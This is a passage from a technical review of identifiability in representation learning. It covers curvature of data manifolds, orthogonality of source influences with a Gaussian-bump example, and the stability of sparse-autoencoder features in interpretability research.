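In *Computing the Riemannian curvature of image patch and single-cell RNA sequencing data*, Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz (2021) measured the curvature of real data. As in Hessian eigenmaps, they fitted a flat patch to the neighbours of each data point. They then fitted a quadratic function to the neighbours' distances from that patch and calculated the curvature from its coefficients. They reported the scalar curvature, which sums the curvature over all pairs of perpendicular directions. It is zero for a flat surface and 2 for an ordinary sphere of radius 1.

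With 10,000 points from such a sphere, the average error was −0.17. Another method, based on how heat spreads over the surface, gave values above 3 and would have needed about ten million points to reduce the error to 0.5.

They applied the quadratic method to about 420,000 high-contrast patches of 3 × 3 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. Earlier work had found that the most common patches lie near a Klein bottle, a closed surface with one side. Its two coordinates are the orientation of the stripes in the patch and the balance between a steady change in brightness and a light or dark band. The estimated curvature was nonzero and resembled that of a Klein bottle with random noise added to each pixel.

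A length-preserving decoder is therefore a poor model of these patches, but the result is not evidence against conformal or orthogonal decoders, because both exist locally on every two-dimensional surface. The Klein bottle does cause a global problem, because turning the stripes by 180 degrees gives the same patch as reversing the second coordinate. Two sources that fill a rectangle cannot describe every patch exactly once, so theorems that assume an invertible mixing function on a rectangle do not apply to the complete set of patches.

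Sritharan and colleagues also studied gene activity in about 10,000 human blood cells, 120,000 cells from mouse embryos and 1.3 million mouse brain cells. They assumed the data had three, three and five dimensions, respectively, and found regions of significant curvature in each data set. Changing the assumed dimension by one gave similar results. This is evidence against length-preserving decoders for such data. It doesn't rule out conformal decoders, since a curved space can be conformally flat, as a sphere is. Testing for conformal decoders would require estimating the Cotton tensor for the first two data sets and the Weyl tensor for the third.

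Noise makes all these measurements harder. Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025), in *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data*, studied curvature estimates based on how much the tangent plane turns between neighbouring points. An error in the estimated plane usually points in a random direction, which in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true turn. The measured turn is then roughly the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are the true turn and the error. With an error of 0.1 radians, a true turn of 0.1 is measured as about 0.14, and a flat surface looks curved because its true turn of zero is measured as 0.1.

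Chen and colleagues show that in high dimensions a naive estimate may have almost no chance of being close to the true value. They correct the estimate with a model of the noise, and test this on spheres of up to twelve dimensions. Even the corrected estimate can't test for flatness in the sense we need, because the tangent plane also turns along a rolled-up sheet of paper, which is flat in that sense.

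### Random directions in high dimensions

Measuring orthogonality directly would require knowing the true sources, but one can argue that we should expect orthogonal influences. Two random directions in a space with m dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√m. For a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, this is 0.009, which corresponds to an angle within about half a degree of perpendicular. For ten sources with random influences, the IMA contrast would average about 0.002.

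Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, turned this into a theorem. They draw the influences of d sources independently from a distribution that favours no direction. For linear mixing, the probability that the contrast exceeds δ is at most

d² exp(−κ(m − 1)δ²/d²)

where κ is a constant. For fixed d and δ, this becomes tiny as the number of observed coordinates grows.

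They extend the bound to nonlinear functions by dividing the range of each source into short intervals. For each interval they draw a new random direction, and the observation moves in that direction as the source crosses the interval. They then add the movements from all the sources and smooth the corners. The resulting function has the form f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + …, so the effect of one source never depends on another. In a photograph, by contrast, the effect of moving a ball depends on how brightly the scene is lit.

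The assumption about random directions is also doubtful for images. Neighbouring pixels tend to change together, which leaves fewer directions for influences to take. If influences were random within a space of 100 dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them would be 0.1, and with 20 dimensions it would be 0.22. Some influences also overlap systematically. If two sources can each only brighten pixels, their influences are orthogonal only if they brighten no pixels in common.

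Even when the argument holds, it may not help us find the sources. Suppose the entries of the influences are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. If we rotate the sources, the new influences have the same distribution as the old ones, so they are just as likely to be nearly orthogonal. The argument therefore makes every rotated version of the true linear model as plausible as the true model.

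### The height and width of a bump

A simple signal shows how familiar factors can fail to be orthogonal. Let a bump have position p, height h and width w, and let its value at time t be

x(t) = h exp(−(t − p)²/(2w²))

Write u = (t − p)/w and g = exp(−u²/2). The influences are

position: (h/w)·u·g

height: g

width: (h/w)·u²·g

Moving the bump raises the signal on one side of the peak and lowers it by the same amount on the other. Changing the height or the width has the same effect on both sides, so the influence of position is orthogonal to both of the others. But raising the bump and widening it both increase the signal. The averages of 1, u² and u⁴, weighted by g², are 1, 1/2 and 3/4, so the cosine between height and width is

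(1/2)/√(1 × 3/4) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

The angle between the influences is about 55 degrees, and the IMA contrast is 0.20. Recording the signal at more points does not bring the influences closer to perpendicular.

If we keep the position and the width w, replacing the height h with q = h√w gives orthogonal coordinates. The signal's energy, the integral of x(t)², is proportional to q², so widening the bump at constant q lowers its peak just enough to keep the energy constant. This quantity is useful to engineers, but a person asked to describe the bump would give its height.

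A training method that favours orthogonality would therefore tend to learn q. If height and width vary independently and their logarithms have equal variance, the logarithm of q has a correlation of 0.89 with that of height and 0.45 with that of width. A model that learned position, width and q would have a mean correlation coefficient of 0.96, which looks like success. Its codes would also be dependent, so a method that requires both orthogonality and independence would have to compromise between them.

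Orthogonality doesn't protect the position either. In the coordinates q, p and w, the squared length of a small change is proportional to

dq² + q²(dp² + dw²)/(2w²)

Position p and width w appear only through dp² + dw², which keeps its orthogonal form in polar coordinates. The codes q, √(p² + w²) and the polar angle of (p, w) are therefore also orthogonal, though the last two mix position with width.

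The surface of bumps is curved, so no length-preserving decoder can describe it, but it is conformally flat. One set of conformal coordinates is

p, w cos φ and w sin φ, where φ = √2 log q

provided q varies by a factor of less than about 85, so that φ stays within one full turn. The data would pass a test of conformal flatness, but nobody would choose these as the factors of a bump. If position, height and width vary independently, assuming independence as well could expose the mistake, because it would rule out these coordinates.

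### Moving, growing and overlapping objects

Donoho and Grimes, whose Hessian eigenmaps appeared earlier, asked in 2005 which families of images are isometric to their parameters. They considered idealised scenes such as a black disc on a white background. Because the disc has a sharp edge, moving it by a small distance δ changes the image over an area proportional to δ, and the distance between the two images is proportional to √δ. Since √δ shrinks more slowly than δ, every path between two images has infinite length. They therefore defined a rescaled length that stays finite.

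With this length, isometry holds for movements of a symmetric object, for a moving horizon and for the expressions of a cartoon face. It also holds locally for several discs that never touch, although the permitted combinations of positions then have gaps.

Isometry fails if the disc can also grow. The rescaled squared length of an influence is the squared speed of the edge, integrated around the circle. For a disc of radius r, this is πr for horizontal or vertical movement and 2πr for growth, because the whole edge then moves outwards at full speed. The three influences are orthogonal, and a suitable choice of units for the radius makes their lengths equal at each point. But that common length grows with r, so the decoder is conformal but not isometric. Size also varies in photographs, because objects look larger as they approach the camera.

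Overall brightness follows a simple rule. Scaling an image x by a common factor changes it in the direction of x itself, and for any other source s,

x · ∂x/∂s = ½ ∂|x|²/∂s

Brightness is therefore orthogonal to another source exactly when changing that source leaves the total squared brightness of the image unchanged. Moving an object across a black background leaves this total unchanged, but enlarging the object or turning its pale side to the camera changes it. The same rule applies to the height of the bump.

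The sparsity and interaction conditions fail in other ways when objects affect each other's appearance. The table covers two objects, or one object and the lighting, at a single setting of the sources.

| Effect | No shared pixels | Contributions add up | Neither set of pixels contains the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial occlusion | Fails at the edge of the front object | Fails | Can hold |
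| Shadow on another object | Fails | For logarithms, if the shadow's outline does not depend on the object beneath | Can fail if the object lies wholly within a soft shadow |
| Reflection in another object | Fails | Fails if the reflecting object can move | Can fail if the reflected object is visible only there |
| Coloured glass | Fails | For logarithms | Fails for an object wholly behind glass whose tint varies |
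| Overall brightness | Fails | For logarithms | Fails |

Matthes and colleagues give partial occlusion, shadows and reflections as examples of what the condition in the last column allows. It does in many scenes, but their theorem requires the condition to hold at every setting.

Occlusion is the most serious problem for additive decoders. Suppose the front object covers a fraction m of a pixel at its edge. The pixel's value is then

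m × front colour + (1 − m) × back colour

Moving the front object changes m, and the effect on the image depends on the colour behind the object. Taking logarithms does not remove this interaction. The weaker condition that allows products of sources doesn't generally help either, because m can be a complicated function of position. If the front object hides the other one completely, the image no longer determines the hidden object's position, so the mixing function is not invertible.

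Taking logarithms also fails to make the effects additive when a reflection adds light to the product of lighting and surface colour. A model of ordinary photographs therefore has to treat additivity as an approximation, even if it holds for each effect separately.

### Sound, gene activity and text

Additivity is much more credible for sound. At ordinary volumes, the pressure waves of several voices add up almost exactly, including their echoes. This holds for the recorded waveform, but many models instead use a spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency at each moment. These strengths do not add, because two equal tones of the same frequency can double in amplitude or cancel, depending on their timing.

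Sparse influence is harder to defend for sound. Two speakers may use different frequencies at a given moment, but over a long recording they may use nearly all the same frequencies. Within a single sound, the bump applies directly if we read x(t) as the changing loudness of a note. The note's peak loudness and duration do not have orthogonal influences.

Gene activity suits sparsity better, since a regulating protein may act directly on only some genes. But one regulator may switch on another, and these indirect effects can make its influence less sparse. Dividing each gene's count by the cell's total count, as biologists often do, can have the same result. Suppose a regulator doubles the activity of genes that made up 10 per cent of the total. The total rises by 10 per cent, so the share of every other gene falls by about 9 per cent, although the regulator does not act on those genes. Without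 this division, the cell's size or the number of molecules captured affects all the counts, much as overall brightness affects all the pixels in an image.

The curvature that Sritharan and colleagues measured also matters for interpreting maps of cells. Syrota and colleagues trained a latent variable model repeatedly on gene activity and found similar clusters each time, but the distances between them changed considerably. They prove that straight-line distances between codes are not identifiable unless the decoder has zero curvature, and may not be even then. They recommend measuring distances along the data surface instead, which does not require recovering the sources.

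Whether text satisfies these restrictions depends on how we represent it. If the coordinates are word counts, the count of a word like "goalkeeper" may depend on one topic and hardly at all on others, which makes anchor features plausible. But the language of a document changes nearly every count, so its footprint contains those of all the topics. If the coordinates are instead the words at particular positions, a topic can affect any position, just as a moving object can affect any pixel. Words are also discrete, so the decoder has no Jacobian unless we replace them with probabilities or other continuous quantities.

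### When a restriction holds only approximately

Defenders of these restrictions can reply that a model need not be exact to be useful. Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning*, tested this for the restriction that the sources' influences are orthogonal. They mixed five sources into five observed coordinates with random neural networks of 2 to 20 layers. Each layer's weight matrix was orthogonal, but the nonlinear functions between layers made deeper networks less orthogonal overall.

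Up to about 10 or 12 layers, the true mixing still had a lower IMA contrast than the Darmois solution. Penalising the contrast during training also improved source recovery. With four layers, this raised the mean correlation coefficient substantially, whereas ordinary penalties on the size of the weights did not help. Beyond about ten layers, the results with and without the contrast penalty overlapped, but the average was still better with it.

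The choice of orthogonal weights mattered greatly. When Sliwa and colleagues instead drew the weights from a uniform distribution, as earlier work on nonlinear ICA had done, the Darmois solutions had a lower contrast than the true mixing at every depth they tried, from two to five layers. Selecting the most orthogonal model would therefore favour the wrong sources. The method tolerates moderate departures from orthogonality, but some ordinary neural networks depart from it too far.

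A small departure from orthogonality can cause a large error. For example, if two standard Gaussian sources have influences of equal length with a cosine of 0.009, the typical value for random directions in a 64 × 64 colour image, the contrast of the true model is only 0.00004. But replacing the sources with their scaled sum and difference makes the influences orthogonal without changing the data distribution. Minimising the contrast therefore selects equal mixtures of the two sources, however small the original cosine was. If one influence is twice as long as the other and the cosine is still 0.009, the error is a rotation of only about a third of a degree.

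Whether approximate orthogonality is enough thus depends on what else distinguishes the sources. Non-Gaussian sources would help in this example, as they do in linear ICA. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* bounds the error under such assumptions when the decoder nearly preserves lengths. The identifiability theorems for orthogonal influences and for structural sparsity require their conditions to hold exactly and give no comparable bound.

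*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* offers a different defence by making orthogonal influence part of the definition of a meaningful concept. Hair length and gender, for instance, can be separate concepts even though they are statistically dependent, because each changes a picture in its own way. On this view, a factor that overlaps with another is badly chosen, and we should describe the bump by its energy instead of its height. The definition is consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that the recovered factors are the ones people use. The paper argues that the definition matches human intuition better than statistical independence does, but it doesn't match intuition for the bump.

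## What the restrictions would give interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by reading its activations, the numbers its units pass from layer to layer. They usually look for features, which are directions in activation space that track something recognisable, such as a dark background in a photograph. An identifiability theorem could guarantee that separate training runs find the same features and that each feature corresponds to a factor in the process that generated the data.

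### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give the two guarantees separate names in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A model is statistically identifiable if any two runs that minimise its loss produce the same representation, up to an error of at most ε and a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if every such run produces a representation that matches a specified factor of the true process, up to the same error and type of transformation. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because two representations close to the same target are close to each other.

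People can agree on an estimate even when it corresponds to nothing in the process that generated the data. For example, if they fit a straight line to data that follow a curve, with enough data they will all get the same slope, although no such number occurs in the process.

Their main theorem concerns agreement between runs, so it assumes very little about the true process. Split a network into an encoder and a decoder, where the decoder is everything after the layer of interest. Suppose that all optimally trained networks compute the same function from input to output, and that the decoder is smooth, invertible and changes short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The encoders of any two runs then agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

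ε = cΔ√((1 + L)² − 1)

where Δ is the diameter of the space of codes and c depends only on the number of codes. If L = 0, the decoder is a local isometry and the error is zero.

The square root makes this bound loose. A distortion of only 1 per cent gives a bound of 0.14cΔ. In one of the paper's examples, a white square moves sideways and grows. If its side can double, the lengths of the influences vary by a factor of √2. Even with the best choice of units, a decoder that uses position and size as its codes then distorts distances by up to 19 per cent, which gives a bound of 0.64cΔ.

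Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by applying linear ICA to the codes. They prove that this fixes the axes up to order and sign, with an error that still shrinks to zero with ε, provided that the ICA objective has a well-defined optimum. The codes do not have to be independent, since ICA is used only to choose the axes. For structural identifiability, the true process must also nearly preserve lengths, the sources must be independent and non-Gaussian, and the network must reconstruct the data perfectly.

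They tested agreement on pairs of networks with the same design and training data. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average difference between the last-layer representations was 0.219 of the diameter when the researchers matched them only by reordering coordinates and flipping signs. ICA lowered this to 0.202, and the best possible rotation, fitted to the paired activations, lowered it to 0.150. ICA thus achieved a quarter of the reduction that the best rotation did. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of their input, it achieved 59 per cent. An older theorem, by Roeder and colleagues, predicts that the last layers of two language models agree up to a linear map, but the best linear map for the Pythia pair still left a difference of 0.131. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot easily check the assumption about distances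 in networks of this kind.

The experiments on structural identifiability used four image data sets with known factors. Applying ICA to the codes of an ordinary autoencoder raised the score for how well each code captures a single factor from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. The experiments also used the true factors to select the training settings, which is impossible with an unlabelled data set.

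Another test used a masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect from the autoencoder's codes whether an experiment had altered a given gene, using images from plates it had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the accuracy score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) was 0.690 with decorrelated codes, 0.705 after ICA and 0.679 after a random rotation. All three versions contain the same information, so the ICA axes were slightly more useful than arbitrary ones, though this does not establish that each axis is a biological factor.

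### Distances without coordinates

Syrota and colleagues avoid the problem of axes by measuring distances along the data surface. As the previous section explained, models of the same data agree on these distances. The method requires no change to training. It compares two codes by drawing a path between them, decoding it, adding up the lengths of the decoded steps, and adjusting the path until that total is as small as possible.

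They trained 30 models with different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. One experiment used three classes of MNIST digits and a decoder that was injective by design. The other used celebrity photographs and an ordinary VAE with 64 codes, whose decoder might not be injective. In both experiments, path lengths varied less between runs, relative to their average, than straight-line distances did.

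Such distances can support the claim that a model treats two types of cell as more alike than two others. We cannot use them to identify which factor separates the types, because two photographs that differ only in lighting may be just as far apart as two that differ only in object size. The distances also depend on how we measure small differences between observations, and each one requires a separate optimisation.

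### Finding concepts in a trained encoder

Researchers often want to explain a decision made by an already trained network. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most training photographs of jack-o'-lanterns had dark backgrounds, and an explanation in terms of a "darkness" direction reveals this cause of the mistake. A direction that mixed darkness with something else could hide it.

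They ask when such directions can be recovered without labels. Their theorems assume that the encoder's output is e = Ds, an invertible linear function of the true sources s, so the nonlinear part of the problem is already solved. They also assume that the encoder is "faithful", meaning that its output does not change when an image changes in a way that no source could cause. The task is to find a matrix M that turns e back into the sources, up to order and scale.

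If the influences of the sources are orthogonal, the gradient of each correct concept with respect to the pixels points along the influence of its source, so we can look for an M that makes the gradients of the concepts orthogonal. Let A = MD be the mixing that remains, and let S₁ and S₂ be the diagonal matrices of the squared lengths of the influences at two images. Orthogonal gradients mean that AS₁⁻¹Aᵀ and AS₂⁻¹Aᵀ are both diagonal. If the squared length of each influence changes by a different factor between the two images, the eigenvalue argument that fixed the axes for Gaussian mixtures shows that A can only reorder and rescale the sources. This holds even if the sources depend on one another. The false orthogonal solutions of earlier sections, such as the bent grid, cannot occur because the assumption of linear encoding leaves only a constant matrix unknown.

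If the brightness of the left half of a sky and that of the right half always have influences of the same length, the condition on lengths fails. Overall brightness and the difference between the halves are then also orthogonal. A stricter criterion requires that the gradients of different concepts share no pixels. It excludes this second pair, because both concepts affect the whole sky. If the true sources never affect the same pixel at the same time, the stricter criterion identifies them from a single image, whatever the lengths of their influences.

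Leemann and colleagues built two sets of simple images with exact encoders, one for each theorem. Each criterion recovered the sources perfectly on the set that met its conditions and failed on the other. They then trained four types of VAE on 3DShapes, with one of three pairs of factors correlated each time. In 11 of the 12 cases, the disjoint criterion gave the highest DCI score. In one of these, it raised a β-VAE's score from 0.50 to 0.64. In the twelfth case, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56.

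For a classifier that represented each image by six numbers and sorted it into one of eight classes, the better method depended on whether the factors were correlated. With uncorrelated factors, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint criterion 0.37. With a moderate correlation between two factors, ICA fell to 0.31 and the disjoint criterion scored 0.39. On photographs of birds, the criterion found a direction that ran from black birds to white ones, but nobody knows the true factors of these photographs. Faithfulness is also a strong assumption for image classifiers, because their outputs often change sharply in response to tiny pixel changes that correspond to no factor.

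### Dictionaries larger than the activation space

Much current work on language models uses sparse autoencoders. These assume that a model represents many more features than it has units, with only a few active at a time. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x by

x ≈ Dz + b

where the columns of D are the directions of the features, z gives their strengths, and b is a constant. Typical numbers are 768 activations, 4,096 features and 40 active features per input.

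The theorems for invertible decoders do not apply here. D maps 4,096 features to 768-dimensional activations, so it sends a subspace of at least 3,328 dimensions to zero, and every activation has infinitely many codes. At most 768 of the 4,096 feature directions can be perpendicular to one another. Uniqueness has to come from the limit on how many features are active.

The classical condition uses the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, codes with at most k active features are unique if the spark exceeds 2k. If two such codes gave the same point, their difference would combine at most 2k directions to give zero, which is impossible with a spark that large. For example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) have a spark of 3. Codes with one active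 feature are therefore unique, but codes with two are not, since the point (1, 1) is both the sum of the first two directions and about 1.41 times the third. There is no known efficient way to compute the spark of a large dictionary, and the condition only concerns codes for a known dictionary.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, a second encoder can reconstruct the activations just as accurately while activating different features. They then give conditions under which two sparse autoencoders agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and sign:

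1. Both reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε.
2. Take all the features that are active on either of two observed activations. For any code that uses only these features, D changes the squared length by at most a fraction δ, which must be below 1 for the condition to exclude anything.
3. Every feature is sometimes the only one that two activations share, and any two features sometimes occur in activations that share none.
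4. The strengths of the active features vary freely enough to fill a region of positive volume.

The remaining disagreement vanishes as ε goes to zero. In the noiseless case, activations with the same k active features fill part of a flat k-dimensional sheet, and both dictionaries must produce the same sheets. If two sheets share exactly one feature, they cross along its direction, so both dictionaries must contain that direction. Features that always occur together never produce such a crossing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Condition 2 is a limited form of length preservation that applies only to small groups of features that occur in the data.

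The researchers compared four designs, training each several times with different seeds. The standard design, TopK, keeps the 40 largest strengths. The other three also allow negative strengths, so one feature can represent both a direction and its opposite. Two of these three add a penalty that encourages condition 2, and one of those two also has an encoder that refines its code in several steps. In the table, overlap is the number of active features that two runs share, divided by the number active in either. The synthetic data come from a random dictionary, and DINOv2 is an image model.

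| Design | Squared error, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Overlap, synthetic | Overlap, Pythia | Overlap, DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| With penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| With penalty and refined encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

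An overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active features, although the directions in their dictionaries have an average cosine similarity of 0.81. Allowing negative strengths raised this number to about 31. The refined encoder was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but the least stable on both real models, even though it reconstructed their activations best. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello attribute this to difficult optimisation. The theorem's first condition was also far from met, because a squared error of 0.15 to 0.18 on activations scaled to unit length leaves about a sixth of the squared length unexplained.

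### Recovering sparse factors from a classifier

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies a classifier trained on inputs that are an invertible function of n true factors, at most k of which are non-zero at a time. The label probabilities depend on the factors only through n′ linear combinations, and n′ may be much smaller than n.

If the network has at least n′ units in its last layer, then at the optimum the part of its activations that affects the answer is provably a linear function As of the factors s. With fewer units, the best representation is generally nonlinear. The learned matrix A also maps exactly the same vectors to zero as the true combinations do. If every non-zero vector that A maps to zero has more than 2k non-zero entries, each activation has only one explanation in terms of k factors.

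This guarantees that the activations contain enough information to determine the factors once A is known. A sparse autoencoder also has to learn A, which is harder. In simulations, a sparse solver with supervision recovered the factors almost perfectly. Unsupervised dictionary learning reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and a lower one when more were active.

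Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs of recovery in trained networks. They predicted that neurons with a clear, selective response would have close counterparts in other networks. This held for all twelve comparisons among four image models and more weakly for language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. The positive results are evidence that the systems agree, but two systems could share a feature that is not a true factor. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse process lies behind real data, and suggest that this may be a philosophical question that data cannot settle.

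### Sparse connections between features

A sparse dictionary describes what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two sparse autoencoders together, one on the input of a network layer and one on its output. The layer in question is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a language model that processes each word position separately. If J contains the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features, the training loss is

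the two reconstruction errors + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

This is the L1 penalty used earlier for sparse decoders, but J now describes a computation inside the network. The full matrix would have around a billion entries for each word position, but only k features are active on each side, so with k = 32 only 1,024 entries need to be computed. Training a pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary sparse autoencoder.

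With a suitable λ, the method made the connections much sparser while making reconstruction only slightly worse, and the features scored about as well as before on automatic interpretability tests. As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network with randomly reset weights. Connections were sparser in the trained network, where the penalty also helped more. By contrast, they report that Heap and colleagues found that ordinary sparse autoencoders scored about equally well for interpretability on trained and random networks. Sparse connections therefore seem a better sign of learned structure than the interpretability of individual features.

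A derivative only describes small changes, so they also tested a larger one by subtracting 1 from the strength of input features, whose median strength was 2.5. The derivative predicted the size of the resulting change almost exactly for 97.7 per cent of feature pairs.

No theorem guarantees that the resulting pair of dictionaries is unique. The closest theorems are those for mechanism sparsity, with input features as the past sources and output features as the present ones, but they assume random noise at each step, and an MLP layer has none. Zheng, Li and colleagues give some indirect support from research on decoders, where they found that a Jacobian penalty usually separated known factors better than a penalty on the codes. So far the method covers one MLP layer at a time, in an older design than most recent language models use.

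### When the guarantees hold but do not help

Even a correctly identified factor need not be a human concept. For the bump discussed earlier, a method that favours orthogonality would find the energy rather than the height. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello ran standard tests of how well their dictionaries capture concepts chosen by people. The standard TopK design detected these concepts most accurately, scoring 0.909, while the three more elaborate designs scored between 0.906 and 0.908. TopK also did best on a test of removing misleading correlations. Greater stability on Pythia did not bring the features closer to the chosen concepts.

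The guarantees also depend on the assumed class of models. Training returns a best dictionary for any activations, whether or not sparse factors produced them. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) studies what such dictionaries look like when the data do not follow a sparse model. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give reasons to think that many concepts do not fit the assumption that each concept has one direction. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week, with the days forming a ring. Moving the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group changed the model's answers smoothly.

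A sparse autoencoder can cover a ring with several features, each active on one stretch, and it can divide the ring in many ways. One training run might produce a feature for Monday and Tuesday, while another produces one for Tuesday and Wednesday. Increasing the strength of one feature can also push the activations off the ring. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups of features whose activity is linked, and treat each group as one concept.

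The activations also may not be an invertible function of the world's factors. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may discard the colour of the wall behind them, and no method can then recover it from the activations. Text often omits factors to begin with, such as the colour of a cup that someone puts on a table. Conversely, activations can contain intermediate results of a calculation, which are not factors of the data but may be what an interpretability researcher wants to find. To establish that the network uses a feature, the researcher must also change the feature and observe the effect on the output.

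Defenders of identifiability reply that features without it are worse. Leemann and colleagues argue that if a method cannot recover known components, we have no reason to rely on it for unknown ones. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call identifiability a "bare minimum" for some applications, because two dictionaries that imply different mechanisms cannot both be correct. In the traffic-light example, we might trace the classifier's error to darkness using one dictionary and to a blend of darkness and the colour orange using another. If both fit the activations equally well, the fit gives us no reason to prefer either, but we would choose different photographs to correct the classifier depending on which we used.

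Bhalla and colleagues dispute the premise for curved concepts, where different dictionaries can be equally valid descriptions of the same shape. The two positions are compatible if we separate claims about the whole shape, such as the ring formed by the days of the week, from claims about a single feature. Two runs can divide the days differently and still both show that the model places Thursday next to Wednesday. But an explanation that attributes an answer to the "Monday and Tuesday" feature depends on a division that the next run may not reproduce.
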